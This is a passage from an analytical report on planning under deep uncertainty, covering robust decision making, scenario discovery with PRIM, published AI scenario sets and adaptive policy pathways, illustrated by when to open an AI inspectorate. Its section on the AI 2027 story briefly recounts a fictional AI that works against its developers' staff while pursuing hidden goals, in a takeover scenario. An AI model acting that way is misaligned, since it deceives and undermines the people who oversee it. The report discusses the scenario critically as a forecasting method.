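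The researchers ran every policy in every future and measured its regret in lost world output. The tax alone and the combination consistently beat the other two policies, so the rest of the study compared only the top two. The five inputs most strongly linked to emissions were climate damage and four factors that determined how easily clean technology spread, including how fast costs fell with adoption.

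The tax alone did best where new technology spread easily or climate damage was low, but the combination was only slightly worse there. Elsewhere the combination did much better, so wrongly choosing the tax led to more regret than wrongly choosing the combination. Similarly, starting the inspectorate too early is a smaller mistake than starting it too late.

Robalino and Lempert then plotted which policy had the higher expected output as they varied the probability that technology would spread with difficulty and the probability that climate damage would be high. The combined policy did better across most of the chart. A reader who preferred the tax alone could see how optimistic they would have to be about both the spread of technology and climate damage.

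As a last check, the researchers used an algorithm to search for futures that contradicted their conclusion by varying the inputs they had not examined closely. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones. This is a much harder test than rerunning the model with a few changed settings, but it could find only futures the model could produce.

*Climate policy decision making in contexts of deep uncertainty* (Workman, Darch and colleagues, 2021) proposes that governments use the same cycle to plan carbon removal. In integrated assessment models, scenarios that keep warming below 2 °C rely overwhelmingly on carbon dioxide removal technologies that are unproven at large scale. Workman and colleagues argue that this reliance comes partly from the models' assumptions, yet has shaped what governments consider realistic. They propose that citizens and officials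 first agree on goals, then test mixes of policies against many possible costs and social reactions. The paper doesn't show which mix would work best, since it only proposes the process, and they accept that this process may take more resources than producing new scenarios with existing models.

### 81 policies for automation

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study of how governments could influence automation, applies RDM to AI policy. Its economic model distinguishes horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from vertical automation, in which machines get better at tasks that are already automated. Replacing call-centre staff with an AI agent is horizontal automation, while replacing a recorded phone menu with the same agent is vertical. Very roughly, horizontal automation follows from growing capability, and falling costs contribute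 to vertical automation.

Sytsma compared 81 policy packages, each a different mix of incentives and disincentives for automation, across thousands of futures. The futures differed in how fast automation spread, how much productivity improved and how much tasks depended on one another. When tasks depend heavily on one another, a company gains little from automating most of its work while the rest stays slow. Sytsma scored the packages on yearly growth in income and in inequality, on regret, and on the share of futures in which they achieved a chosen goal.

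All the best packages strongly encouraged vertical automation, whatever the goal. They differed on whether to encourage or restrain horizontal automation, depending mainly on how hard new tasks were to automate and how quickly automation spread by itself. Many packages achieved moderate growth. Fewer met higher growth targets, and those that did needed more specific technological conditions, even if the government accepted more inequality. Sytsma suggests that governments consider strong support for vertical automation and moderate limits on horizontal automation, particularly if they want to keep growth at its historical rate while containing inequality.

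This advice assumes that officials can tell the two kinds apart. A company that buys an AI agent may use it to improve its old software and replace staff in the same month, and a tax credit for one purpose would help pay for the other. Sytsma acknowledges the difficulty and calls for better ways to measure the difference in firms and industries. Until those exist, the finding is more useful for guiding research than for writing tax law.

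The study also describes the share of futures in which a package succeeds as a probability, but this is correct only if the sampling reflects how likely each future is. Even a package that succeeds in thousands of futures has been tested in only one economic model, which measures success by income and inequality. In that model, a policy that makes AI safer but slightly slows growth would look like a pure loss.

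A later RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), deals with missing benefits of that kind by calculating how large they would have to be to change a decision. It compares AI that assists people with AI agents that work autonomously. On average, giving up autonomous agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if the benefits left out of the model, such as safety and stability, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. People who think autonomous agents could cause a catastrophe may accept that trade-off and others will reject it, but both groups can use the figure if they trust the growth estimates behind it.

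### Four scenarios for the US budget

Economists more often write a few scenarios by hand. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) use four to study the US federal budget over 30 years. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios because they consider doing so exceedingly difficult. Each scenario builds on the official projection, in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175%. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and capital can't explain.

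| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Who gets the extra income | Workers who lose work | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion | None | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | The top fifth | None | 49% of GDP lower |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | The top fifth | 2% | 49% of GDP lower |
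| Capital wins | 1 point | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 6% | 49% of GDP lower |

The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but the same debt. Its extra income goes to capital, which the government taxes at a lower rate, and this happens to cancel out the effect of faster growth on debt. Dynan and colleagues calculate that if labour shared in the gains, debt would be lower by 94% of GDP. A scenario family would vary growth and the share going to capital separately, so a reader could see this effect at every growth rate.

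The hand-built set is much easier to discuss. A member of Congress can remember four stories and connect each with a policy, such as wage insurance for people who have to take worse-paid jobs. But the economists themselves list several possibilities that the set leaves out, including a future in which AI has little effect and one in which it helps lower-paid workers most.

The debt figures may depend more on an assumption about government spending than on anything about AI. Of the 39-point improvement in the first scenario, 30 points come from assuming that government spending grows more slowly than the economy. In the past, Congress has kept much of that spending roughly stable relative to GDP. As in the terrorism insurance debate, the result depends heavily on what future politicians do, so an RDM study would include their behaviour among the uncertain inputs.

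Dynan and colleagues also don't test each policy in every scenario. They recommend considering policies that would be useful in several futures, such as a small programme for displaced workers that the government could expand later, or one that starts automatically when unemployment stays high. They think the cost of this insurance might be modest if the worst never happens, but they don't estimate it, although it is the first figure a finance ministry would ask for. This cost is the policy's regret in the mild scenarios.

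### When the measures disagree

Critics object that an analyst can change the answer by choosing a different measure of robustness. In the inspectorate example, a standard of 5 favours starting now and a standard of 1.5 favours waiting. Defenders can reply that the measure reflects what people want, so it ought to affect the choice. That is a good answer if the decision-makers set the standard before they see the results, but not if an analyst picks it afterwards.

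Dent, French and Zachary (2020), in *Decision making for future energy systems*, warned Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, that a few extreme scenarios usually determine the result of a minimax regret analysis. The people who choose those scenarios may have little contact with the decision-makers. In the inspectorate example, if an analyst leaves out the three fastest futures, the largest regret of waiting drops from 15 to 5.7. The largest regret of starting now stays at 6, so minimax regret then favours waiting.

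Britain's grid planners have used minimax regret for years, under the name "least worst regret". Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, a report for the National Energy System Operator, tested it on the 32 possible combinations of five grid upgrades in four scenarios. The rule selected all five upgrades. When the researchers raised the cost of that choice in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04%, it selected only four.

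The £10 million change was only 0.04%, but it was large compared with the differences between the best options, since the original choice had a largest regret of only £1.5 million. The example mainly shows that those options were too close to separate when costs were so uncertain. The minimax regret choice alone doesn't show how close the other options were.

Palmer and colleagues recommend robust Bayesian analysis instead. The analyst tries every combination of probabilities for the scenarios and records which option has the lowest expected cost for each one. In the original example, building all five upgrades had the lowest expected cost for 99.4% of the combinations. After the £10 million change, a different option came first, but for only 57% of them, which showed the planners that the choice was close. For the inspectorate, if the three rates of cost decline are equally likely, the method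 favours starting now for about 83% of the possible combinations of probabilities for the three doubling times.

These percentages can also mislead. The report suggests telling ministers and the public that there is, for example, 90% confidence that an option is best. But the 90% would be a share of the probability combinations the analyst tried, most of which nobody believes. It would be safer to tell ministers which beliefs would change the choice.

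Dent and Zachary, two of the three people who advised Ofgem, also worked on the grid operator's report, so the two reports are not independent criticisms. Their point about extreme scenarios is still sound, because anyone can check it by removing a scenario and repeating the calculation.

### Does RDM waste what people know about probabilities?

Expected-utility theorists, who hold that a rational person weighs each outcome by its probability, have the more fundamental objection that minimax regret gives the same answer however unlikely the bad future is. If everyone were 99% sure of a 12-month doubling time, the rule would still require the government to start now, even though waiting would have a much lower expected loss. Simply counting the futures in which a plan succeeds doesn't avoid the problem, because it treats every future as equally likely.

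Theorists can add that choosing a start date already implies a view of the probabilities. Officials should use any evidence they have about how likely a 12-month doubling time is.

This objection is convincing against minimax regret used alone, but much weaker against an RDM study that ends with a threshold. Such a study uses probabilities only after it has shown which ones affect the decision. Even if experts never agree on a full set of probabilities for nine futures, they may well agree that one probability is below 61%. If they can't, the government at least knows where to look for better evidence. When good data exist, as they do for machine failure rates, there is little reason to delay using them.

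Dent and colleagues similarly think RDM and traditional decision analysis differ mostly in emphasis, since both look for a decision that works well across many scenarios. They see RDM's main advantage as efficiency, because analysts can discard weak plans early without studying them in every future. They also point out that RDM needs constant contact between analysts and decision-makers, which is difficult when the two work for different organisations. Palmer and colleagues had similar doubts and did not shortlist RDM for the grid, partly because they considered it complex and hard to explain to the public.

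## Reducing thousands of futures to a few that people can use

Managers can't do much with a list of 120 futures in which their plan fails. In the Californian water study, they could act once the analysts found that the failures shared three conditions. Whoever shortens such a list also chooses which futures its users will ignore.

Analysts can narrow thousands of futures to a few by running the model and looking for patterns in the results. They can also skip the model runs, pick a few contrasting futures by judgement and write a story about each, as the UK government has done for AI.

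### Finding where a plan fails

In scenario discovery, a "scenario" is a region of the parameter space, such as all the futures in which capability grows slowly. Analysts usually search for these regions with an algorithm called the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, sets out the steps:

1. Run the plan in every future and label each run 1 if the plan fails and 0 if it succeeds.
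2. Draw a box around all the futures. Try cutting a thin slice, for example 10% of the futures, from the low end and the high end of each input, and keep the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
3. Repeat until the box holds too few futures to judge. The result is a series of boxes, each inside the last.
4. Choose one box, and push its sides outwards again wherever this does not lower the share of failures.

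A person makes the choice in the last step, using two measures:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all futures inside the box

A box misses many failures if its coverage is low and raises many false alarms if its density is low. Shrinking a box usually improves density but reduces coverage. As a third test, Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, asks whether the boxes and their defining inputs are few enough for people to understand.

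The inspectorate example is small enough to do by hand. Starting now is the worse of the two start dates in four of the nine futures, so those four count as failures. A box around all nine has a coverage of 100% and a density of 44%. With so few futures, each cut has to remove a whole row or column of the grid:

| Futures that the first cut removes | Failures among the six that remain | Density |
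|---|---|---|
| 4-month doubling time | 4 | 67% |
| 12-month doubling time | 1 | 17% |
| Cost falls threefold a year | 2 | 33% |
| Cost falls thirtyfold a year | 3 | 50% |

PRIM first removes the futures with a doubling time of 4 months. The best second cut removes those at 8 months, which leaves the three at 12 months. Starting now is the worse choice in all three, so the density is 100%. The box holds three of the four failures, so the coverage is 75%. Officials can remember the result as "starting now is a mistake if the doubling time is a year". Someone who worries more about missing a failure than about false alarms could choose the earlier box, a doubling time of 8 months or more, which has 100% coverage and 67% density.

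The 12-month box misses the future in which the doubling time is 8 months and costs fall threefold a year. Starting now has a regret of 6 in that future, as large as any in the grid, while one future inside the box has a regret of only 1.5. Coverage counts failures whatever their size, so analysts should check which failures a box leaves out. They can also run PRIM again on the futures outside the first box. A second box would capture the missing future, but officials would then have two scenarios to remember and two inputs to think about.

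Another limitation is that boxes have straight sides, so they can only approximate the true boundary, which is a curve. Waiting is better if the agent arrives after about 6.1 years. With a doubling time of 8 months, the agent arrives that late if costs fall by less than a factor of about 5 a year, but with a doubling time of 12 months, it does so at any factor below about 56. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* tested a method that makes slanted cuts and found that it did not outperform the established ones.

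### PRIM on a larger set of runs

EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the 2010 analysis in which Ben Bryant and Robert Lempert introduced scenario discovery. The data come from 882 runs of a bioenergy model with nine uncertain inputs, and 89 of the runs are cases of interest. PRIM offered a choice of boxes, including these:

| Box | Coverage | Density | Inputs restricted |
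|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box | 51% | 100% | 6 |
| Larger box | 75% | 77% | 4 |
| Larger box without its weakest restriction | 76% | 72% | 3 |

The smallest box contains no false alarms, but it misses half the cases and takes six conditions to describe. The last box takes three conditions: scarce biomass, an expensive fallback supply, and demand that responds weakly to price. It misses a quarter of the cases, and PRIM found no second box that met the required standard.

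Later cuts are less reliable than early ones because fewer runs remain. With 882 runs and 10% cuts, the first slices contain about 88 runs each, but after twenty cuts a slice contains only about 11. If a tenth of the futures in some region are failures, a slice of 11 will contain none of them almost a third of the time, and PRIM may cut in the wrong place. Analysts can check for this by repeating the search on random samples of the runs. In the bioenergy data, PRIM picked the same three inputs in all ten repetitions. It picked the fourth, the cost of making fuel from woody plants, in nine, although a separate statistical test could not rule out chance.

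Some models are too slow to run thousands of times. For these, Arzamasov trains a fast statistical model on existing runs, uses it to label many new points and applies PRIM to those points. In tests this cut the runs needed by 75% on average, though any mistakes in the fast model carry over into the box PRIM finds.

Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, address a different weakness of PRIM. It always takes the cut that looks best at the time, so it can miss a better box reachable only through a worse first cut. They search many random subsets of the runs and inputs, then keep the boxes that no other box beats on both coverage and density.

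Decision trees are the main alternative to PRIM. They divide the whole space into regions and often achieve better coverage and density. However, *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) reports that researchers have generally found PRIM more useful for policy, because a tree may have too many regions to follow. On the bioenergy data, the tree had eight regions, and the best covered 61% of the cases.

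### Choosing climate pathways after the model runs

Scenario discovery can also help choose scenarios for general use. When climate researchers were developing the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), one proposal was to make them differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard to adapt to a changed climate. Experts would write the storylines, and modellers would then put numbers to them.

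Rozenberg, Guivarch and colleagues (2014), in *Building SSPs for climate policy analysis*, objected that experts might pick the wrong driving forces. For example, a more urban world would face different climate dangers from a rural one, but it is hard to guess which would be more vulnerable. They proposed working "backwards" by running a model for many combinations of driving forces, then using the results to find which forces mattered.

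The scenarios combined three population paths, three speeds at which poorer economies catch up with richer ones, and two settings each for international capital flows, energy habits, fossil fuel supply and low-carbon technology. This gave 144 runs of a world energy and economic model, one of which did not finish.

The model treated each region's people as a single average consumer and could not represent inequality, so Rozenberg and colleagues added it to the results afterwards. They made two versions of each run, one in which the poorest fifth's share of national income rose by a third by 2090 and one in which it fell by a third. This produced 286 futures, which they sorted by how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt. They then used algorithms to look for what the futures in each group had in common.

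The most important forces were energy-saving habits, equality within countries, and how far poorer economies caught up. The result for equality is not very surprising, because Rozenberg and colleagues suggest measuring how hard it is to adapt partly by the share of people below the poverty line, which an assumption about poor people's incomes was likely to affect. Rozenberg and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of the method.

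They had trouble explaining the middle scenario, SSP2. The inspectorate example shows why this can happen. Suppose officials want a "middle" scenario in which the affordable agent arrives after 5 to 6.5 years. Three futures qualify:

- an 8-month doubling time with a tenfold yearly fall in cost (5.3 years)
- a 4-month doubling time with a threefold fall (5.9 years)
- a 12-month doubling time with a thirtyfold fall (6.4 years)

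The medium scenarios have three different doubling times and three different rates of cost decline. The only box that holds all of them is the whole grid, which has a density of 33%. A planner who asks for a "medium" AI scenario may therefore get one of several quite different worlds.

### Scenarios chosen in advance

The UK's Government Office for Science began with narrative scenarios about AI, which it made in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five critical uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

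GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set with six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty. Cost is scored only as part of distribution and access, along with the number of leading companies and the quality of open-weight models.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Cost, according to the story |
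|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | Competition on price makes AI widely affordable |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | Cheap open-weight models are good enough for most uses |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | A shortage of computing limits use of the best systems |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | AI is cheap for most uses; the best systems are expensive for heavy research |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | Publicly available systems cost much less than human workers |

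The access score is a poor guide to price. Transformation Economy has the lowest possible score because two American companies dominate the market, yet an AI worker there costs far less than a person. In none of the five scenarios do very capable agents exist for years while most organisations can't afford them. Augmented Growth comes closest, since organisations there have to ration their computing. The set also has no take-off with wide access to the best systems, and no slowdown in which a few companies control an expensive frontier.

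GO-Science also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption, even though laws, costs or public distrust could keep adoption low. It doesn't say how likely each scenario is, and it leaves out UK government action so that officials can test their own policies against the scenarios.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning. It assumed high capability and kept only the last three scenarios, which makes sense for a department asking how hospitals should use advanced AI. Doing the same when choosing the inspectorate's start date would be a serious mistake, because slow capability growth is the main reason to wait. Discarding the slow scenarios would nearly settle the question in favour of starting early before officials had compared the dates.

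The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, also wrote five scenarios. CFG's *The future of AI* builds them from two variables: whether capability grows fast or gradually, and whether one developer dominates or several compete. The scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. Each has two endings, which makes ten futures in total.

To arrive at the two variables, CFG first listed 25 parameters and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether powerful open-weight models are available. These questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten narratives, and revised the narratives after consulting 20 experts.

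Some of the discarded futures were plausible. CFG left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more for policy. A reader who treats the scenarios as a representative sample of possible futures will therefore think open models are more dangerous than CFG does. CFG also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it judged that governments would not otherwise treat AI as such a high priority. Readers who disagree can't use the scenarios to test a policy for that case.

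None of the nine questions is about cost. Prices do appear in the stories, as in Plateau, where capability stalls but developers keep making models smaller and cheaper until they run on phones. After writing the narratives, CFG added the assumption that the computation used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau, 3-fold in Big AI, 3.25-fold in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with growth slowing later. These figures make the stories easier to compare, but they don't give the price of any ability, so nobody can place the five scenarios on the inspectorate's grid.

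Sets like the UK scenarios still give every department the same starting point for plans on schools, defence or tax, which scenario discovery can't do. A box such as "doubling time of 12 months" is useful only for setting one inspectorate's start date. A department could use the shared set to think broadly, then run scenario discovery on its own plan to look for dangerous futures that the set leaves out.

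### What one detailed story can do

The 2025 story AI 2027 is much more detailed than either set. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the story, explains that many people had warned of an AI takeover without working out how it would happen. He and his co-authors wanted a concrete version that others could dispute or build on.

Writing the story month by month meant that its events had to fit together. AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027, and China responds by stealing the leading American company's model, which narrows the American lead. When staff later find signs that the AI is working against them, a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down with a rival only months behind. A grid of doubling times and prices leaves out such events, so it could not show how an earlier security failure makes a later safety decision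 harder.

Lifland and his co-authors also wanted an ending in which the world slowed down long enough to make AI safe with a comfortable margin. Lifland says they tried for a while but had trouble writing one that seemed realistic, because it needed such favourable geopolitics. In the more hopeful ending that they published, a few months' delay is enough, partly through luck. Their difficulty showed them which assumptions a safer path would need, though it doesn't prove that such a path is impossible.

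Detail also makes it possible to check a story against events, and few scenarios give readers as much to check as AI 2027. In 2026 the AI 2027 team compared its story with events and estimated that progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the story, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, AI able to replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. The team judged the early 2026 chapter, on coding automation, to be very accurate. It judged the mid-2026 chapter less accurate because it saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, as happens in the story.

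But the grade covers only the part of the story that has already happened. The theft, the committee's vote and the AI's hidden goals all come later. A story with the same first year followed by a long plateau would have earned much the same grade, so it is little help in choosing between the two stories.

The grade also depends on the authors' own choices. They left some older predictions out of the comparison and did not grade one about Chinese computing because they had too little data. They had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers when the story began, which reduced the measured pace. A single figure for pace cannot show whether some trends moved more slowly than others. Capability could advance at 90% of the expected rate while costs fell at 50% of theirs, and an average would hide the difference that matters to the inspectorate.

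### Why detail makes a story less likely

A story can't be more probable than any one of its parts:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If a story contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often rate a detailed account as more likely than one of its own parts, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

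Lifland accepts the trade-off. He and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and they knew that many of the details were unlikely. For instance, they gave the AI a specific set of goals that Lifland recalls thinking were perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would produce a story that is too calm. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A writer who included one particular shock would probably pick the wrong one.

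Readers also remember a story's most specific claim. Lifland says the title AI 2027 led many people to focus on the exact year more than he and his coauthors had expected. When they began writing, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that outperforms people at almost everything was 2027, but it had moved later by publication. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone, was 2030. Moving the story's events by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, so they made few changes to its timing. With a scenario family, an analyst can make that kind of change by adjusting one number and running the model again.

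AI 2027 has two endings, partly so that readers would not think the team was too confident in one. The team also hoped that others would write rival scenarios, but co-author Eli Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. Without good rivals, a single scenario dominates the discussion, even if its writers never wanted it to.

### Do scenarios lead to better decisions?

Phadnis (2017) searched the literature on scenario planning and managers' judgement and found only three experiments, all with students. Two tested whether scenarios made people more or less confident and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, scenarios made people less sensitive to how a problem was worded, and participants rated their own decisions more highly.

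*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants used a computer tool to explore a large set of strategies for managing a fishery and recommend one, with several goals to balance and great uncertainty about the outcome. One version of the tool presented the uncertainty as alternative scenarios, and the other presented it as forecasts, meaning best-estimate probabilities.

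The two groups explored the strategies in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well across the full range of uncertainty. Gong and colleagues attribute this mainly to the scenario group paying more attention to the worst cases.

If the worst cases were rare and guarding against them was expensive, the forecast group may have chosen well. Lempert helped develop robust decision making, and the experiment measured success by that method's standard. Because the participants compared several futures, the result supports giving people a set of scenarios rather than a single vivid story.

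Scenarios can also make decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, some participants saw only past demand for a product, while others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario. The second group chose production levels further from the optimum. They tended to focus on the scenario that matched the latest demand figure and discount the other. Officials who read a fast and a slow AI scenario just after a striking new model comes out could easily focus on the fast one and discount the slow one.

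### Writing a story for one point in the family

A planner can keep much of the value of a story by writing it for a chosen point in the family. The coordinates fix the main dates, and the writer fills in the rest. The fast, expensive future that is missing from the UK scenarios is a good candidate. In the worked example it has a doubling time of 4 months and a threefold yearly fall in cost:

| Years from now | What the coordinates fix |
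|---|---|
| 1 | Agents can do jobs that take a person 8 days |
| 1.7 | Agents can do 32-day jobs, at 100 times the cost of a person |
| 2.7 | The same job costs 33 times as much as a person |
| 4 | It costs about 8 times as much; an inspectorate begun today opens |
| 5.9 | It costs the same as a person |

The writer now has to explain who would pay 100 times a person's wage. Perhaps a bank under cyberattack needs a month's work done by morning, or a defence ministry has a task that it can't show to outside staff. If so, the first users are few, rich and secretive, and inspectors struggle at first to identify them. The writer would not have found that problem from the formula alone. The writer also has to explain why costs fall so slowly. One consistent answer is that sellers have little reason to compete on price because so few customers buy these agents.

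The writer should label which details of the story come from the model and which are invented. Here, the model produced the 1.7 years and the writer invented the bank. Rozenberg and colleagues made a similar distinction when they added their assumptions about inequality to finished model runs. Labeling also helps with the conjunction problem, because officials can reject the detail about the bank and still accept the date. The chance of this exact story is close to zero, so officials who want a probability should assign it to a range of futures, such as all those with a doubling time below 6 months.

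A single story would still lead readers to focus on one future, so the planner needs at least a second, from a part of the family where the other start date is better. One option is a 12-month doubling time with costs that fall tenfold each year. In that case, 32-day agents first appear after five years and become affordable after seven, so an inspectorate begun today has little to inspect for three years. Both stories should follow the same hospital, bank and ministry, so that readers can see which differences come from the two rates.

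Sometimes an invented detail affects the decision. If secretive early users could do serious harm before ordinary organisations can afford agents, the government may need inspectors in less than two years, well before the date the formula gives. The analyst should then add another uncertain input to the model, the price early users will pay, and run the whole family again.

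## Plans that change as the rates become known

Starting the inspectorate today and starting it in year 3 are both fixed plans, because the government would choose a date now and keep to it whatever happened to AI. An adaptive plan leaves part of the choice until later but prepares for it now. Officials take some first actions and pick signposts, which are measurable quantities that show which future is coming true. They also set a trigger value for each signpost and prepare a response in case the signpost reaches it. For the inspectorate, officials could draft the law first, use the doubling time of the time horizon as the signpost, and begin recruiting at once if the doubling time is short.

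In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) trace this way of planning back to 1927, when the philosopher John Dewey argued that governments should treat policies as experiments. Their method, DAPP, estimates how long each policy will keep working and then joins policies into sequences. They tried it on freshwater supply in the Netherlands.

### How long a lake can supply enough water

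The IJsselmeer, a lake behind a sea dam, is one of the two main reservoirs in the lower Rhine delta. In dry periods, farmers irrigate with its water, and water managers use it to flush out salt that seeps in from the sea. Drier summers and a higher sea level would both increase demand for this water.

Haasnoot and colleagues first defined success as a hundred years with no floods, no harm to nature, and a water shortage no more than once in ten years. A policy reaches its "adaptation tipping point" when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets this definition. The year this happens is the policy's "sell-by date", which differs between scenarios.

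To estimate when the tipping points would occur, they took earlier model results on how many centimetres of lake water the country would need in average, dry and extremely dry years in 2050 and 2100. They assumed that the climate and the economy change at a constant rate, and looked for the year when the need exceeds what a policy can provide. To use invented numbers, if the present rules provide 20 cm in a dry year, and the need grows from 11 cm today to 26 cm in fifty years, it rises by 0.3 cm a year and passes 20 cm after 30 years.

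Thirty years was also roughly their estimate for the real policy. They dated ten other actions in the same way, using expert judgement where they had no model results. Five of them show the range:

| Action | Keeps working until | Relative cost (0 to +++) |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the lake 0.1 m in spring, with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | 0 |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | + |
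| Raise the lake 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | + |
| Raise the lake 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | ++ |
| Switch to crops that tolerate drought or salt | After 2100 | ++ |

The researchers then drew the possible sequences like a metro map. Each action is a line, and planners change to another line before the first one ends. The researchers ruled out illogical routes, such as starting with the largest measure, which the government can add later and may never need. People who trust the state, the market or nature preferred different routes, but all could accept more efficient water use as the first step. A large rise in the lake's level isn't needed before about 2080. To keep it possible, the government can restrict building outside the dikes now, and engineers can allow for a different water level whenever they replace a sluice.

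The dates are rough. Newer model results moved the present policy's sell-by date from about 30 years away to about 50. The tipping point is more stable because it is a physical condition. Dutch Water Sector reports a similar case at the Maeslant Barrier, which protects Rotterdam from storm surges. Two metres of sea-level rise could force the authorities to close it permanently, perhaps by the end of the century. If the sea rises faster than expected, that date will come sooner, but the threshold will still be two metres.

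A trigger has to come before the tipping point, because most responses take time. The present policy of having no inspectorate reaches its tipping point in year *T*, when the 32-day agent becomes affordable. Building an inspectorate takes four years, so the last start date that avoids delay is *T* − 4. In two of the nine futures that date has already passed, and in two more it comes within 16 months.

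### Watching for a year before deciding

Suppose the government watches the doubling time for a year. It then starts at once, unless the doubling time turns out to be 12 months, in which case it waits until year 3. With the same losses as before (5 for each year late, 2 for each year early) and equal weight on the nine futures, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Average loss | Largest regret |
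|---|---|---|
| Start now | 4.7 | 6 |
| Start in year 1, whatever happens | 4.5 | 5 |
| Watch for one year, then decide | 3.7 | 5 |
| Watch for two years, then decide | 5.3 | 10 |
| Start now, and pause if the doubling time is 12 months | 3.2, if pausing is free | 6 |

Most of the benefit of watching for a year comes from learning the doubling time, which lowers the average loss by 0.8, on top of the 0.2 from starting a year later. In the fastest future, however, the inspectorate opens as late as it would with a fixed start in year 1.

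Waiting for evidence does better than starting now only if the evidence arrives within about 21 months. If it takes two years, waiting does worse because too little time is left to build.

The evidence also has to be right. If the officials mistook every 8-month doubling time for a 12-month one, they would delay in six futures instead of three, and the average loss would rise to 5.2. The opposite mistake would make them start in year 1 every time, with an average loss of 4.5. Mistaking fast growth for slow growth is therefore much more harmful than the reverse, so the government should delay only when growth is clearly slow.

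Under the last plan in the table, the government starts construction today and stops work for three years if the doubling time turns out to be 12 months. This beats watching first as long as a pause costs less than about 1.4, which is the cost of eight months of idle inspectors. It also opens the inspectorate no more than a year late in all nine futures, which was the health ministry's condition. A real pause might cost more, since trained staff would leave and test equipment would age. Like the Dutch, the government could begin with steps that keep their value, such as the law and the training courses, and buy the equipment last.

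*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives a more general reason to act before the evidence is complete. When harm can spread quickly, the case for strong intervention may weaken with time. For example, closing borders in a pandemic works best early, when officials know least. This reason to act early is weaker where harm builds up slowly and early action is hard to undo.

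### Which signposts can separate the futures

A useful signpost has to affect the decision and change visibly within the time available. In the worked example, the doubling time affects the decision more than the price does. Compared with starting in year 1 regardless, learning the doubling time saves 0.8 on average, learning how fast costs fall saves 0.4, and learning both saves 1.3.

A year may still be too short to measure the doubling time well. Over twelve months, the time horizon grows 2-fold if it doubles every 12 months, 2.8-fold if it doubles every 8, and 8-fold if it doubles every 4. If a test's estimate of that growth can be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, officials could confuse a 12-month doubling time with an 8-month one, but not with a 4-month one. They would at least avoid the most damaging mistake, waiting when growth is very fast.

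Cost at fixed capability can't be observed until the capability exists, and in the nine futures a 32-day agent takes between 1.7 and 5 years to arrive. Until then, officials have to follow the price of a shorter job, such as a four-day one. Prices seem to fall faster for new abilities than for old ones, so officials should choose a job that agents have only just learned to do. They should also fix the test, the success rate and the source of prices in advance, because published rates of decline differ so much that two ministries could otherwise each pick the one that suited them.

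Capability indices combine many tests, which reduces the noise from any one of them. On Anthropic's internal index, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points before October 2025 to about 29 afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on METR's assessment of the company. After three months, those two rates would differ by only 3.5 points, less than the five points by which a single release raised the record on Epoch AI's similar public index in November 2026. After a year the gap would be 14 points, which is much harder to mistake for the effect of one good model. Even with about a year of data and access to internal records, METR's interval for the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which is wider than the gap between an 8-month and a 12-month doubling time. Converting index points into the length of task that an agent can do adds further error.

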